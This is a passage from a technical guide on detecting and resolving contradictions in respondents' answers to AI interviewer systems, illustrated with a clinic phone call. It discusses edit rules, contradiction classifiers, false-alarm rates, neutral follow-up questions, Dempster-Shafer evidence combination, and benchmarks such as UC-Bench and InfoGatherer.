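The problem seen with o1-mini could also occur in a clinic that uses one model for the interview and another for extraction. If the caller says stress is causing her headaches and the interviewer model agrees, the extraction model may record stress and leave out the headaches. Separate fields for the caller's symptoms and what she thinks is causing them would let the nurse judge the symptoms for herself.

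## Methods for detecting contradictions between answers

The transcript of the clinic call contains everything needed to spot the conflict about the caller's medicines, but interviewer models often carry on regardless. A developer can therefore add a separate check that runs before the call ends. Repeated extraction compares two records of the same words, whereas these methods compare the caller's answers with each other:

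| Method | Input | Output | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules between fields | the record | the broken rules and the fields most likely to be wrong | anything that never reached a field |
| Pairwise classifier | two statements | the probability that they conflict | conflicts among three or more statements |
| Language model reading a list | all the respondent's statements | the conflicting statements, with a reason | conflicts with something the respondent only implied |

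### Rules between fields

Statistics offices were checking questionnaires for contradictions long before language models existed, using rules about which answers are possible. A rule may cover one field (age must be between 0 and 120) or several (nobody under 15 is married). A broken rule shows that something in the record is wrong, but not which field. In 1976, the statisticians Fellegi and Holt published a method for narrowing down where the error is, and the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints their paper in full.

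Suppose the clinic's form also has a field for the due date, and the record of another call reads "not pregnant", "six months" and a due date three months away. The method has four steps:

1. The clinic states its rules as combinations of values that must not occur together. One rule forbids a number of months for a caller who isn't pregnant. Another forbids a due date when the number of months is empty.
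2. The software works out what else these rules imply. If a caller isn't pregnant, the months field must be empty, and if the months field is empty, so must the due date be. The two rules together therefore also forbid a due date for a caller who isn't pregnant.
3. The software finds the rules that the record breaks. This record has a number of months without a pregnancy, and a due date without a pregnancy.
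4. The software looks for the smallest set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule. The "pregnant" field appears in both broken rules, so it is enough on its own.

If $B$ is the set of broken rules and $F_r$ is the set of fields in rule $r$, the last step means finding the smallest set of fields $S$ for which

$$S \cap F_r \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } r \in B.$$

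Fellegi and Holt proved that changing the fields in $S$ can always satisfy every rule, as long as the software has worked out all the implied rules. Without the implied rule in this example, the record would break only the rule about pregnancy and months, and emptying the months field would seem to fix it. But the record would then have a due date without a number of months, which the clinic's other rule forbids.

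Given this result, the interviewer model should ask, "Are you pregnant at the moment?" If the caller says yes, changing that one field makes the record consistent.

Fellegi and Holt prefer to change as few fields as possible because, when errors are rare, one wrong field is more likely than two. This reasoning fails when one mistake puts wrong values in several fields. For example, the caller may have been talking about her sister, who is six months pregnant and due in three months. Then "not pregnant" is correct and the other two values are wrong. Statistics offices often let a computer replace the suspect value, which in this case would turn a correct answer into an error. An interviewer model can instead use the method only to choose its question. Fellegi and Holt also thought it worthwhile to go back to the respondent whenever possible, rather than "manufacturing" data.

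Sometimes changing any of several equally small sets of fields could repair the record. If the due date were six months away and another rule required it to match the number of months, the record would break three rules, and changing any two of the three fields could fix it. Some statistics offices therefore give each field a confidence weight and look for the set with the lowest total weight, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*. The clinic could give a low weight to a due date that the model had calculated and a high weight to a plain "yes" or "no" from the caller.

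The same article shows that the method handles swapped values badly. When Statistics Netherlands compared automatic corrections with those of human editors, the editors had sometimes corrected a record by swapping two values, such as a cost and the matching revenue. The method counts a swap as two changes, so it alters only one of the values if it can. Likewise, if a caller gave her two blood-pressure figures in the wrong order, the method would pick out one figure to ask about, when the model should read back both.

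The rules also have to link the fields closely enough to expose errors. In an experiment in the United Nations volume, two Spanish statisticians planted errors in 81,360 consistent records and ran a program based on the method. One field determined which later questions a person had to answer, so many rules involved it. The program made 6,495 changes in that field for 6,504 planted errors. In another field, which the rules linked to only one or two others, it made 1,832 changes for 6,620 errors, leaving at least 72% of them uncorrected.

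Rules would miss both conflicts in the original clinic call. Five is a possible number of months for a pregnant caller, and "none" under medicines breaks no rule if the tablets were never recorded in a field. The clinic could add a field for long-term conditions and flag "high blood pressure" together with "no medicines". But some people with high blood pressure take nothing for it, so that combination would be a reason to ask, not proof of an error.

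### Time and scope

To compare statements that are not in fields, the software has to know what each one is about and when it applies. The result for the caller's medicines changes twice as the software adds this information:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes no medicines | She takes blood-pressure tablets | yes |
| She takes no medicines on Thursday | She took blood-pressure tablets until Monday | no |
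| She took no medicines in the past month | She took blood-pressure tablets until Monday | yes |

The top row gives the right result by luck, because it would also report a conflict for someone who stopped taking her tablets two years ago. Only the bottom row uses the period that the clinic's field covers.

The software should therefore store each statement's exact words, the person and period it concerns, and the question it answered. The person matters because two statements about "my sister" could concern different sisters. In a similar example from *VISTA*, a speaker's brother is out of town in one claim and in the city in another. The claims could be about two brothers if read alone, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

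The software also has to mark corrections, or it will report the caller's "five" and "six" as a conflict. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a system for scoring conversations, stores what the speakers have established and checks new statements against it. If a user deliberately revises something, for example with "change that to", the system identifies the earlier fact as revised and filters it out. Storing a date with each fact also helps when facts go out of date without being corrected, as in *STALE*.

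### Comparing two statements at a time

Programs that compare statements grew out of a task called natural language inference. In this task, a classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither.

In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) adapted this task to dialogue. They paid people to continue existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. The resulting 17,713 contradictory dialogues became part of a dataset called DECODE.

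Their classifier pairs the newest message, $u_n$, with each earlier message by the same speaker. If $f(u_i, u_n)$ is the probability that a pair conflicts, the score for the new message is the highest of these:

$$p = \max_{i} f(u_i, u_n)$$

The program reports a contradiction if $p$ is above 0.5. It also reports which earlier messages led to that result, information an interviewer model would need in order to ask a useful question.

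Nie and colleagues compared this pairwise classifier with one that read the earlier conversation as a single text. On DECODE's own test, the single-text version was more accurate, at 96.9% against 93.2%. They then removed the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that no contradiction was left. The pairwise version correctly reported no contradiction in 78.4% of these dialogues, and the single-text version in only 34.4%. The single-text version had evidently learned to recognise messages that sound like contradictions without checking whether they contradicted anything earlier.

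Half the dialogues in DECODE's test were contradictory, but in unedited conversations between people and chatbots, only 381 of 8,933 chatbot messages contradicted an earlier one. The pairwise classifier caught 74.3% of these, but only 23.9% of the messages it flagged were contradictory, so it found about 280 real contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. Contradictions would probably be even rarer in ordinary use, because some participants had been trying to provoke them.

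Pairwise comparison has two weaknesses that matter in interviews. First, the software must rewrite a short answer such as "None" as a full statement, such as "The caller takes no medicines", before it can detect a contradiction. Second, three statements can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. A respondent might say that four people live in her home, that two are adults and that three are children. A rule that adults and children must add up to the total would catch this, but a classifier that compares only two statements at a time can't.

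People also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) had three people judge each of thousands of chatbot replies. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a job applicant mentions a promising interview, then says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview.

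When at least one of three judges saw a contradiction in a chatbot's reply, all three agreed in only 30.4% of cases. They agreed in 78.4% of cases when the contradictions were ones people wrote on purpose for the DECODE dataset. A detector trained and tested on deliberate contradictions may therefore score higher than it would on unplanned ones. During an interview, the model can ask the respondent to clarify an ambiguous answer.

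### Giving a model the whole list

A language model can check all the answers together. A model first splits the answers into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. A model then reads the full list and reports which claims conflict and why. Because it reads all the claims together, it can notice, for example, that a total of four people conflicts with a count of two adults and three children.

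Existing systems use variations of this procedure on other kinds of text. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) extract factual statements from a mental health chatbot's reply and have a model score how badly they conflict, from 1 to 10. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) split a user's question into claims, then check whether each claim is true and whether any two are inconsistent. A model can check the year of a Nobel Prize from its own knowledge, but not whether a caller is pregnant, so an interviewer model could use only the consistency check. Neither paper reports the accuracy of that check separately.

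*VISTA* does provide figures, from 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without, all from Sato and colleagues' collection. Each model tried the task in three ways:

| Model | Claims without the dialogue | Claims with the dialogue | Dialogue with a simple instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
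| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

GPT-5's F1 score for detecting contradictions was 15.2% without the dialogue and 86.4% with it. As the example of the brother suggests, splitting a conversation into claims can remove the context that shows two claims are about the same thing. Developers of interviewer models should therefore give the checking model the transcript as well as the list of claims.

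The list itself helped some models more than others. When the researchers removed the claims from earlier turns but kept the dialogue, DeepSeek's score fell from 72.7 to 50.0 and GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1. For a strong model, the main benefit of a list may be that software can attach dates and exact words to each claim, and not that the model finds more contradictions. (Llama's high score in the last column is misleading, because it called almost every dialogue contradictory.)

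### How false alarms add up

A check that is right about almost every pair of statements can still be wrong about most of the contradictions it reports. Suppose each interview produces 20 statements. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190.$$

Suppose also that one interview in ten contains a single contradictory pair, that the check detects 90% of real contradictions, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. With $m$ pairs and an average of $c$ contradictions per interview, a detection rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

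$$\frac{sc}{sc + f(m - c)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 189.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The software can improve this a lot by comparing only statements about the same or linked fields. If that leaves 15 pairs per interview, and the real contradictions are among them, the share rises to about 38%:

| In ten interviews | All 190 pairs | 15 related pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 1,900 | 150 |
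| Real contradictions found | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 38% |

If the check compared all 190 pairs of answers and the interviewer model asked about every flagged pair, each caller would get about two needless questions. If the check compared only the related pairs, about one caller in seven would get a needless question. For half the flagged pairs to be real contradictions when comparing all 190, the check could wrongly flag at most about one pair in 2,100.

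To compare the right pairs, the software has to group statements by subject rather than by the question that prompted them. The caller mentioned her tablets when asked for her phone number, so software that grouped by question would never compare that statement with "no medicines".

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how many contradictions such a filter can miss. Their system checks a new document against a collection by selecting passages with similar meanings and asking GPT-4o-mini whether each pair conflicts. The prompt tells the model to look first for claims about the same thing, measure and period. In a test with 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, 84.2% of the pairs were similar enough to pass the filter. If the clinic's filter missed the same share, the check in the example would find 76% of the contradictions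 instead of 90%, and 34% of its alarms would be real.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is also lower than the rates in their tests. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 9 of 396 pairs of document passages (2.3%) and 20 of 600 pairs of simple sentences (3.3%). Of the 20 false alarms on simple sentences, 19 came from the 150 neutral pairs, in which neither sentence supported or contradicted the other. Most pairs of statements in an interview are also neutral, but many are about less closely related subjects, such as a phone number and a pregnancy, and so are easier to rule out as contradictions.

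Zahweh and colleagues intended to drop low-confidence alarms, but this had no effect on the sentence tests because the model always gave its alarms a confidence of at least 0.85. A stricter prompt didn't help either. It required both sentences to describe the same attribute of the same thing in the same period, with values that could not both be true, yet the model still flagged 49% of the neutral sentence pairs as contradictions.

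GPT-4o-mini also missed some contradictions. When two document passages differed only in one name or number, it often detected the difference but treated it as unimportant. This is a concern for records, because a field such as months of pregnancy contains only a number.

A model that reads the whole conversation doesn't make 190 separate decisions, but it can still raise false alarms, as the unnecessary corrections in CPB-Bench showed. In *VISTA*'s test, GPT-5 with the simple instruction had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 86.8%. Since half the dialogues were contradictory, it must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent ones. If the clinic ran this check after each of ten answers, again with one contradiction in every ten interviews, only about 10% of the alarms would be real. If it ran the check once, just before the end of each call, about 55% would be real, assuming the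 same error rates. The error rates might well be worse for a whole call, but checking once gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Conflicts that nobody signals

The most detailed recent test of conflicts between a person's own statements is UC-Bench, by Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*. It contains 300 cases in English and Chinese, based on collections of chats with AI assistants. A model reads the conversation and gives the user's latest message one of three labels:

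- Normal dialogue: the message is compatible with what the user wanted before. The benchmark has 87 such cases.
- Explicit revision: the user openly replaces or cancels an earlier requirement. There are 86 of these.
- Implicit conflict: the message is incompatible with an earlier requirement, but the user doesn't say that anything has changed. There are 127 of these.

In the paper's example of an implicit conflict, a user asks for a trip plan for his wife and kids, then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He may have forgotten about the children or booked a babysitter, so the assistant should ask which is true.

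| Model | Implicit conflicts found | Average F1 over the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, trained for this task | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1% | 72.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.1% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, without the training | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0% | 50.5% |

The general-purpose models often labelled implicit conflicts as normal dialogue and rarely raised them without being asked. When 16 models simply replied to the user in 60 of the implicit cases, they pointed out the conflict 19.8% of the time on average, and the best model did so 31.7% of the time.

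Asking a model to label conflicts can catch fewer of them than letting it reply normally. In those 60 cases, GPT-5.5 pointed out the conflict 30% of the time when it replied normally, but chose the right label only 11.7% of the time. It may apply a stricter standard when it has to call something a conflict than when it can mention a possible problem in passing. Developers should therefore test the checking prompt itself, because a model that asks sensible questions may still label conflicts poorly.

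The small Qwen model improved after training on 2,487 examples, most of them with artificial follow-up messages. Training the same model on examples from an earlier method gave almost as high a detection rate (82.7%) but an average F1 of only 69.3%, so it made more mistakes elsewhere. The paper doesn't report how many of the conflicts flagged by the trained model were real. Even if most were, the share would be lower in interviews where few people contradict themselves, because implicit conflicts make up 42% of the benchmark.

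UC-Bench also tests requests to an assistant, which people can change whenever they like, so it counts simply giving a new value that is incompatible with the old one as an explicit revision. This rule would be unsafe for facts about the respondent, such as the month of pregnancy, where an unexplained new number is a reason to ask the respondent about the change.

The models' explanations suggest why they missed so many conflicts. Wang, Zhu and Ning had recorded which two requirements conflicted in each case, and when a model's explanation didn't mention them, the model usually labelled the message as normal. In the trip example, the model has to infer that a holiday with children should suit children, because the user never says so. Similarly, the clinic's caller never says "I took medicine this month". A model has to infer this from "my blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday" and add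 it to the list of claims. Otherwise, a check that uses only the list will miss the conflict with "no medicines".

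## Methods for resolving a contradiction once it is found

Once a check has flagged "no medicines" and "my blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday" as a conflict, the clinic's software still has to put something in the medicines field. It has five main options:

| Option | When it works | In the clinic call |
|---|---|---|
| Take the later answer | The respondent signals a correction, or the fact can change | She says she counted wrong, so six months replaces five |
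| Ask the respondent | She is still on the line and probably knows | "When did you last take one?" |
| Keep both answers and mark the field as disputed | The call has ended, or she isn't sure | A nurse sees both statements and follows up |
| Weigh the evidence | Other answers bear on the question | She also gives the name and dose of the tablets |
| Check an outside source | A good record exists | Her pharmacy has a list of her prescriptions |

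Software that overwrites old values keeps the later answer by default. Similarly, He et al. found that language models given instructions with conflicting requirements were more likely to satisfy the later one.

### When the latest answer is wrong

Keeping the latest answer works for corrections and for things that change, such as an address. It fails for questions whose true answer can't change from yes to no. If the clinic's caller said that penicillin once gave her a rash, and later said she had no allergies, keeping the later answer would delete the allergy.

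Interviewers for a large Canadian survey asked people whether a doctor had ever told them they had various long-term conditions, then asked again about three years later. Andreacchi, Brini and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Methods to Resolve Inconsistent Self-Reporting of Chronic Conditions*, compared the answers of 45,184 people aged 45 to 85 about 35 conditions. Of those interviewed in person, 32% contradicted themselves by changing at least one answer from yes to no, as did 40% of those interviewed by phone.

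People may deny a condition they reported earlier because their symptoms have eased, they think they are cured or they have learned that the diagnosis was wrong. Those who contradicted themselves did about as well on cognitive tests as everyone else, but they had typically reported four conditions in the first interview, compared with two for the others. So people with more complicated medical histories are more likely to give conflicting answers.

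Andreacchi and colleagues tried three other policies on the people interviewed in person:

- **Keep the first answer.** Every "yes" stands.
- **Use other answers.** The "yes" stands if the person had also given supporting details in the first interview, such as their age at diagnosis or a treatment.
- **Ask.** The survey software reminded people of their earlier "yes" and asked, "Since that interview, has the diagnosis changed?" If they said no, it restored the "yes".

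Using other answers restored more than 93% of the contradicted diagnoses for every condition except osteoporosis, where it restored 13%. Asking had its highest rate for an underactive thyroid, where it restored 53%, and it restored 7% for heart attacks.

The researchers didn't check either method against medical records, so the results don't show that using other answers is more accurate. The supporting details came from the same interview as the original "yes", and only people who had said yes were asked for them. Someone who wrongly believed she had arthritis could also have given an age at diagnosis. And if someone said that the diagnosis had changed, the researchers counted the contradiction as unresolved, even though the diagnosis may really have changed.

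The choice of policy made little difference to the overall statistics. The share of people with two or more conditions rose by 0.6 percentage points when contradictions were resolved by asking the person, 1.6 points when they were resolved using the person's other answers, and 3.8 points when the first answer was kept. A researcher estimating how common illness is might be able to accept these differences, but a clinic needs the right answer for each patient.

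### Asking without suggesting the answer

The Canadian follow-up question, "Has the diagnosis changed?", presupposes that there was a diagnosis. Someone who never had the disease but had said yes by mistake could truthfully reply that nothing had changed, and the software would then record the disease. The question also mentions the earlier "yes" without mentioning the recent "no".

A neutral question repeats both statements and doesn't suggest which is right. These are some ways to ask about the medicines:

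| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "So you do take medicines, then?" | Pushes her towards "yes" and doesn't establish when she took them |
| "Were the tablets from an old prescription?" | Supplies an explanation she never gave |
| "Which is right, no medicines or blood-pressure tablets?" | Makes her choose, although both statements may be true |
| "You said you take no medicines, and you also mentioned blood-pressure tablets that ran out on Monday. What have you taken in the past month, if anything? It's fine if you're not sure." | Repeats both statements, gives the period and lets her say that both are true or that she doesn't know |

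The last wording is long for a phone call. "When did you last take one?" is quicker and will often be enough. But repeating both statements gives her a chance to correct a mishearing, for instance if she had actually said "my mum's blood-pressure tablets".

The model should take the conflicting statements from the transcript, not from the extracted record. If a respondent said "nothing at the moment" and the extraction step shortened this to "none", the missing words "at the moment" would explain the conflict.

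If the person isn't sure, the model should record that and move on. Pressing them could lead them to guess, or even to form a false memory, as suggestive questions can.

No experiment seems to have compared wordings of a question about conflicting answers, so the case for neutral wording rests on broader evidence about leading questions.

### Using the reply

A model's earlier interpretation can still affect what it writes after it gets a clear reply. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A user made an ambiguous request for writing, a plan or code, and then clarified it. In one small test, the models succeeded 17.5% of the time after an ordinary clarification, and 27.5% of the time when the researchers also told them to discard their earlier assumptions and start again. With that added instruction, a judge model found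 no remaining traces of the wrong interpretation.

In another small test, models that answered immediately committed to the wrong interpretation 40% of the time. Models that asked for clarification first never did, but some traces of the wrong interpretation still appeared in their output. The traces disappeared only when the model resolved the ambiguity and then generated its answer from scratch.

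The effect may be smaller for a medicines field, which is much simpler than a plan or a program. Still, after the caller replies, it would be sensible for the clinic to rerun the extraction for that field and any field that depends on it, rather than have the model edit the old entry.

Even when both answers are kept, a summary can omit the conflict. In the same study, when the models summarised conversations that were still ambiguous, 62.5% of the summaries presented the matter as settled. A nurse who reads only a summary may therefore never learn that the caller gave two answers. The disputed field itself should contain both statements in the caller's own words, because the nurse would learn little more from the label "disputed" alone than from a blank.

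### When a question is worth asking

A model that asks about every possible conflict will annoy people. He et al. instructed models to look for conflicting requirements and ask about them before starting work. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked about 40% of those with none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the software's best guess is wrong, and $q$ the probability that the value is still wrong after a question. If a wrong value costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, the expected costs are

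$$\text{guess: } pL \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } c + qL,$$

so the model should ask when

$$(p - q)L > c.$$

Suppose a question takes half a minute and a wrong entry under medicines does as much harm, on average, as losing 60 minutes. That average includes rare serious harm and the many cases where nothing happens. Suppose also that the best guess is wrong half the time, and that the value is still wrong 10% of the time after a question. The average loss is then 30 minutes from guessing and 6.5 minutes from asking, including the time the question takes.

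If the call has already ended, a nurse can ring back, which takes ten minutes. The table compares all three options in minutes, using invented numbers:

| Conflict | Guess | Ask during the call | Ring back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, real conflict | 30.0 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Medicines, alarm from an unreliable check | 1.4 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| Best time to ring | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10.1 |

The middle row assumes that only 4.5% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a check that compared all 190 pairs of statements. At that rate, a half-minute question about medicines is still worthwhile, but ringing the caller back is not. In the last row, a wrong value wastes only two minutes, and the software's guess is wrong 20% of the time without a question and 5% with one, so it is better to take the later answer without asking the caller.

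The calculation unrealistically treats every question as equally harmful. A fifth needless question may make the caller hang up before the clinic has collected the remaining answers. The harm from a wrong value is also hard to estimate when most mistakes are harmless and a few are dangerous. But for medicines and allergies, a wrong value is so much worse than an extra question that even a rough estimate favours asking.

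Existing systems use simpler rules. Lin and colleagues propose asking whenever an unresolved detail would change the output by more than a set amount. This rule accounts for how much the detail matters, but not directly for the burden of asking. *DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic chatbot that asks about a patient's symptoms when its confidence score is too low and it hasn't reached its question limit.

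DocCHA's score for medical history combines how many relevant topics the patient has covered, how relevant the answers are and how certain each one sounds. It doesn't compare the answers with each other. "I take no medicines" and "my blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday" both sound certain, so these contradictory answers could raise the score and make DocCHA less likely to ask another question.

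### Separating ignorance from conflict

To weigh the evidence, the software needs a way to express how strongly each answer supports a value. With ordinary probabilities, it might give "takes medicines" a 50% chance both when nobody has asked about medicines and when the caller has given two equally convincing, opposite answers, but the clinic needs to know which happened.

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents the two situations differently. It lets some belief stay uncommitted, which means that this belief supports no particular value. Nobody asked about the allergies field, so all the belief for that field is uncommitted and there is no conflict.

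Now suppose that the caller's first answer gives a belief of 0.6 to "no medicines", and her remark about the tablets gives 0.8 to "takes medicines". The rest of each is uncommitted. To combine them, the software multiplies every part of one by every part of the other:

| | Takes medicines (0.8) | Uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **No medicines (0.6)** | conflict: 0.48 | no medicines: 0.12 |
| **Uncommitted (0.4)** | takes medicines: 0.32 | uncommitted: 0.08 |

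The conflict, usually written $K$, is 0.48, because that much of the combined belief supports two values that can't both be right. Dempster's rule drops this part and divides the others by $1 - K = 0.52$ so that they add up to 1. This step is called normalising:

$$\frac{0.12}{0.52} \approx 0.23, \qquad \frac{0.32}{0.52} \approx 0.62, \qquad \frac{0.08}{0.52} \approx 0.15.$$

The result is a belief of 0.23 in "no medicines" and 0.62 in "takes medicines", with 0.15 uncommitted. The rule assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same person in the same call.

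### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh argued that normalising can produce absurd certainty. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Normalising discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and raises the belief in a brain tumour to 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

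A milder version can occur in a yes/no field. If one statement supports "no medicines" with weight 0.99 and the other supports "takes medicines" with weight 0.999, the conflict is about 0.989. Dempster's rule still yields a belief of 91% in "takes medicines". A record that showed only the 91% would hide the almost total conflict between the two statements.

Defenders of the rule reply that the fault lies in the inputs. Each doctor completely ruled out the other's favoured diagnosis by giving it a probability of zero. If both doctors are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. The remedy is to allow for the chance that a source is wrong. If each doctor is only 90% reliable, the software multiplies their beliefs by 0.9 and leaves the remaining 10% uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives 47% each to meningitis and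 concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% uncommitted.

Others prefer to change the rule. Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflict into the uncommitted part instead of dropping it. For the medicines field, this gives 0.12 to "no medicines" and 0.32 to "takes medicines", and leaves 0.56 uncommitted. This prevents false certainty, but a vague answer could produce the same three numbers, so the software can no longer distinguish ignorance from conflict. Philippe Smets proposed keeping the conflict as a separate quantity, which avoids that problem.

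For an interviewer model, recording the conflict before applying a rule matters more than which rule it applies. A high $K$ is a reason to ask the caller, since her reply will usually be more useful than any combination of her earlier statements.

### InfoGatherer

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) uses this theory to decide what to ask a patient or legal client. The system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves passages from medical textbooks or legal texts. A language model uses them to build a network that links the possible conclusions to facts the user can report, such as a fever.
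2. The model reads the passages behind each link and decides how much belief they give to each value, or to a small group of values. The rest stays uncommitted. Yager's rule combines passages that disagree.
3. For each fact it hasn't asked about, the system estimates how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty. It first prefers questions that narrow down vague belief, then questions that help it choose between specific conclusions.
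4. It asks the best question, turns the reply into beliefs and updates the network.
5. It stops when one conclusion reaches 85%, after sharing any belief in a group of conclusions equally among them. If none does within 15 turns, it gives no answer.

The researchers tested the system on 1,273 medical exam questions and 211 questions from US bar exams. They removed facts from each question, and a language model playing the user revealed them when asked. To see whether Dempster–Shafer theory helped, they also built a version that used ordinary probabilities:

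| Model and subject | Correct, InfoGatherer | Correct, ordinary probabilities | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, medicine | 69.3% | 67.5% | 7.4 against 8.3 |
| GPT-5 nano, law | 66.5% | 61.3% | 5.9 against 6.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 68.1% | 64.2% | 7.1 against 8.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 64.3% | 57.9% | 5.4 against 5.7 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The 5.2-point difference in law with GPT-5 nano is about 11 questions. Existing methods that didn't use the network did worse, especially in law, where the best of them scored 32.8% with GPT-5 nano and 60.8% with Qwen3. Part of the system's advantage over those methods therefore comes from the network and the documents rather than the theory.

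The researchers didn't plant contradictions in the users' answers, so the results don't show that the system can resolve them. The system would probably handle the clinic call badly. It gives a clear answer a belief of 1, so the answer "none" and the mention of tablets would produce a conflict of 1. Dempster's rule can't combine them, because it would have to divide by zero. Yager's rule would leave all the belief uncommitted, as if nobody had asked about medicines.

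The system also wouldn't ask the question again, because it asks only about facts it has no answer for yet. It might not detect the conflict either, since it applies each reply only to the fact it asked about, and the caller mentioned her tablets when asked for her phone number.

An appendix to the paper recommends that software track conflict separately and not silently turn it into ignorance. This is good advice, but the system combines answers with Yager's rule, which does turn conflict into ignorance. To use the method in an interview, a developer would need to store the conflict value $K$ for every field and reopen the question when $K$ is high.

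The beliefs are also a weak point, because a language model assigns them and there is no obvious way to establish that "I take none" should get 0.6 rather than 0.7.

### Checking an outside source

Some conflicts can only be resolved with information the respondent doesn't have. *DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a doctor makes the diagnosis. In one test case, the patient had taken an antibiotic every night for a long time but couldn't remember its name. She had lung scarring caused by the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Neither the system nor the doctor included this among their three suggested diagnoses, though the system did recommend finding out which antibiotic she had taken. Asking her more questions would probably not have produced the name, but her prescription records would have.

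Outside records have gaps too. *How accurate are self reported diagnoses*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, compared survey answers with hospital records in England and found substantial disagreement. It counted a reported diagnosis as a false positive if the person had no matching hospital admission. But doctors can diagnose some conditions without admitting the patient, so a missing admission doesn't always mean the person was wrong.

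In the clinic call, the pharmacy's records would be the better source for the name and dose of the tablets. They would show when the caller collected the tablets but not whether she took them, so the clinic still has to ask her what date she last took one.

### Reading the record back

Reading the record back lets the respondent correct errors that no check has flagged. In DiagLink, a panel beside the chat shows the patient's history as the model fills it in. At the end, patients review the summary and change anything that is wrong before it goes to the doctor.

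Zhou and colleagues tested DiagLink with 12 doctors and 12 people playing patients. In the comparison system, the doctor questioned the patient by text chat and could separately consult the same language model and medical database that DiagLink uses. The average time to a diagnosis fell from 18.6 minutes with that system to 7.8 with DiagLink. Participants playing patients rated their understanding of their condition higher with DiagLink, at 4.58 out of 5 compared with 3.83. But the study didn't measure how many errors in the summaries the participants playing patients found or missed. They were 24 years old on average and had studied a written scenario beforehand, so they may have been better at spotting mistakes than many real patients.

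Approval is weak evidence if people skim the summary or assume that the clinic must be right. Suppose that a share $e$ of the values are wrong, and that respondents correct a share $d$ of the wrong ones and approve everything else. The share of approved values that are still wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}.$$

If 10% of the values are wrong and respondents correct 90% of the errors, about 1% of the approved values are wrong. If they correct 50%, 5% are wrong. If they correct only 20%, 8% are wrong, so approval has hardly improved the record. A clinic could estimate $d$ by giving volunteers a set of facts, reading back a record with a deliberate error, and counting how many object. It should tell them about the error afterwards, because a false summary might affect what they remember.

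Even an attentive respondent can approve a wrong value if she misunderstands the field. If the model reads back "Medicines: none", the clinic's caller will probably agree, because that is what she said and she has no tablets left. Asking "You've taken no medicines in the past month, is that right?" states the period but still invites a quick "yes". For the most important fields, an open question such as "What medicines have you taken in the past month?" is safer, because she has to give the answer herself and the software can compare it with the record.

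## Keeping the record under rules outside the model

To resolve a conflict or read the record back, the clinic's software must track which fields are empty, which are in dispute and how often it has asked about each. A language model with only the transcript must infer this again each time it writes, but ordinary code can store it. Developers can therefore let the model interpret speech and phrase questions, while code holds the record, validates values, chooses the next field and limits retries.

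### How FormBharo divides the work

FormBharo, the voice agent for maternal health enrolment in India, follows this design. Once the first model has extracted values from an answer, the code takes over:

1. It checks each value against the rules for that field. A phone number must have ten digits, for example, and a date of birth must be in the past.
2. If a value is missing or breaks a rule, the code has the second model ask again, up to a set number of attempts.
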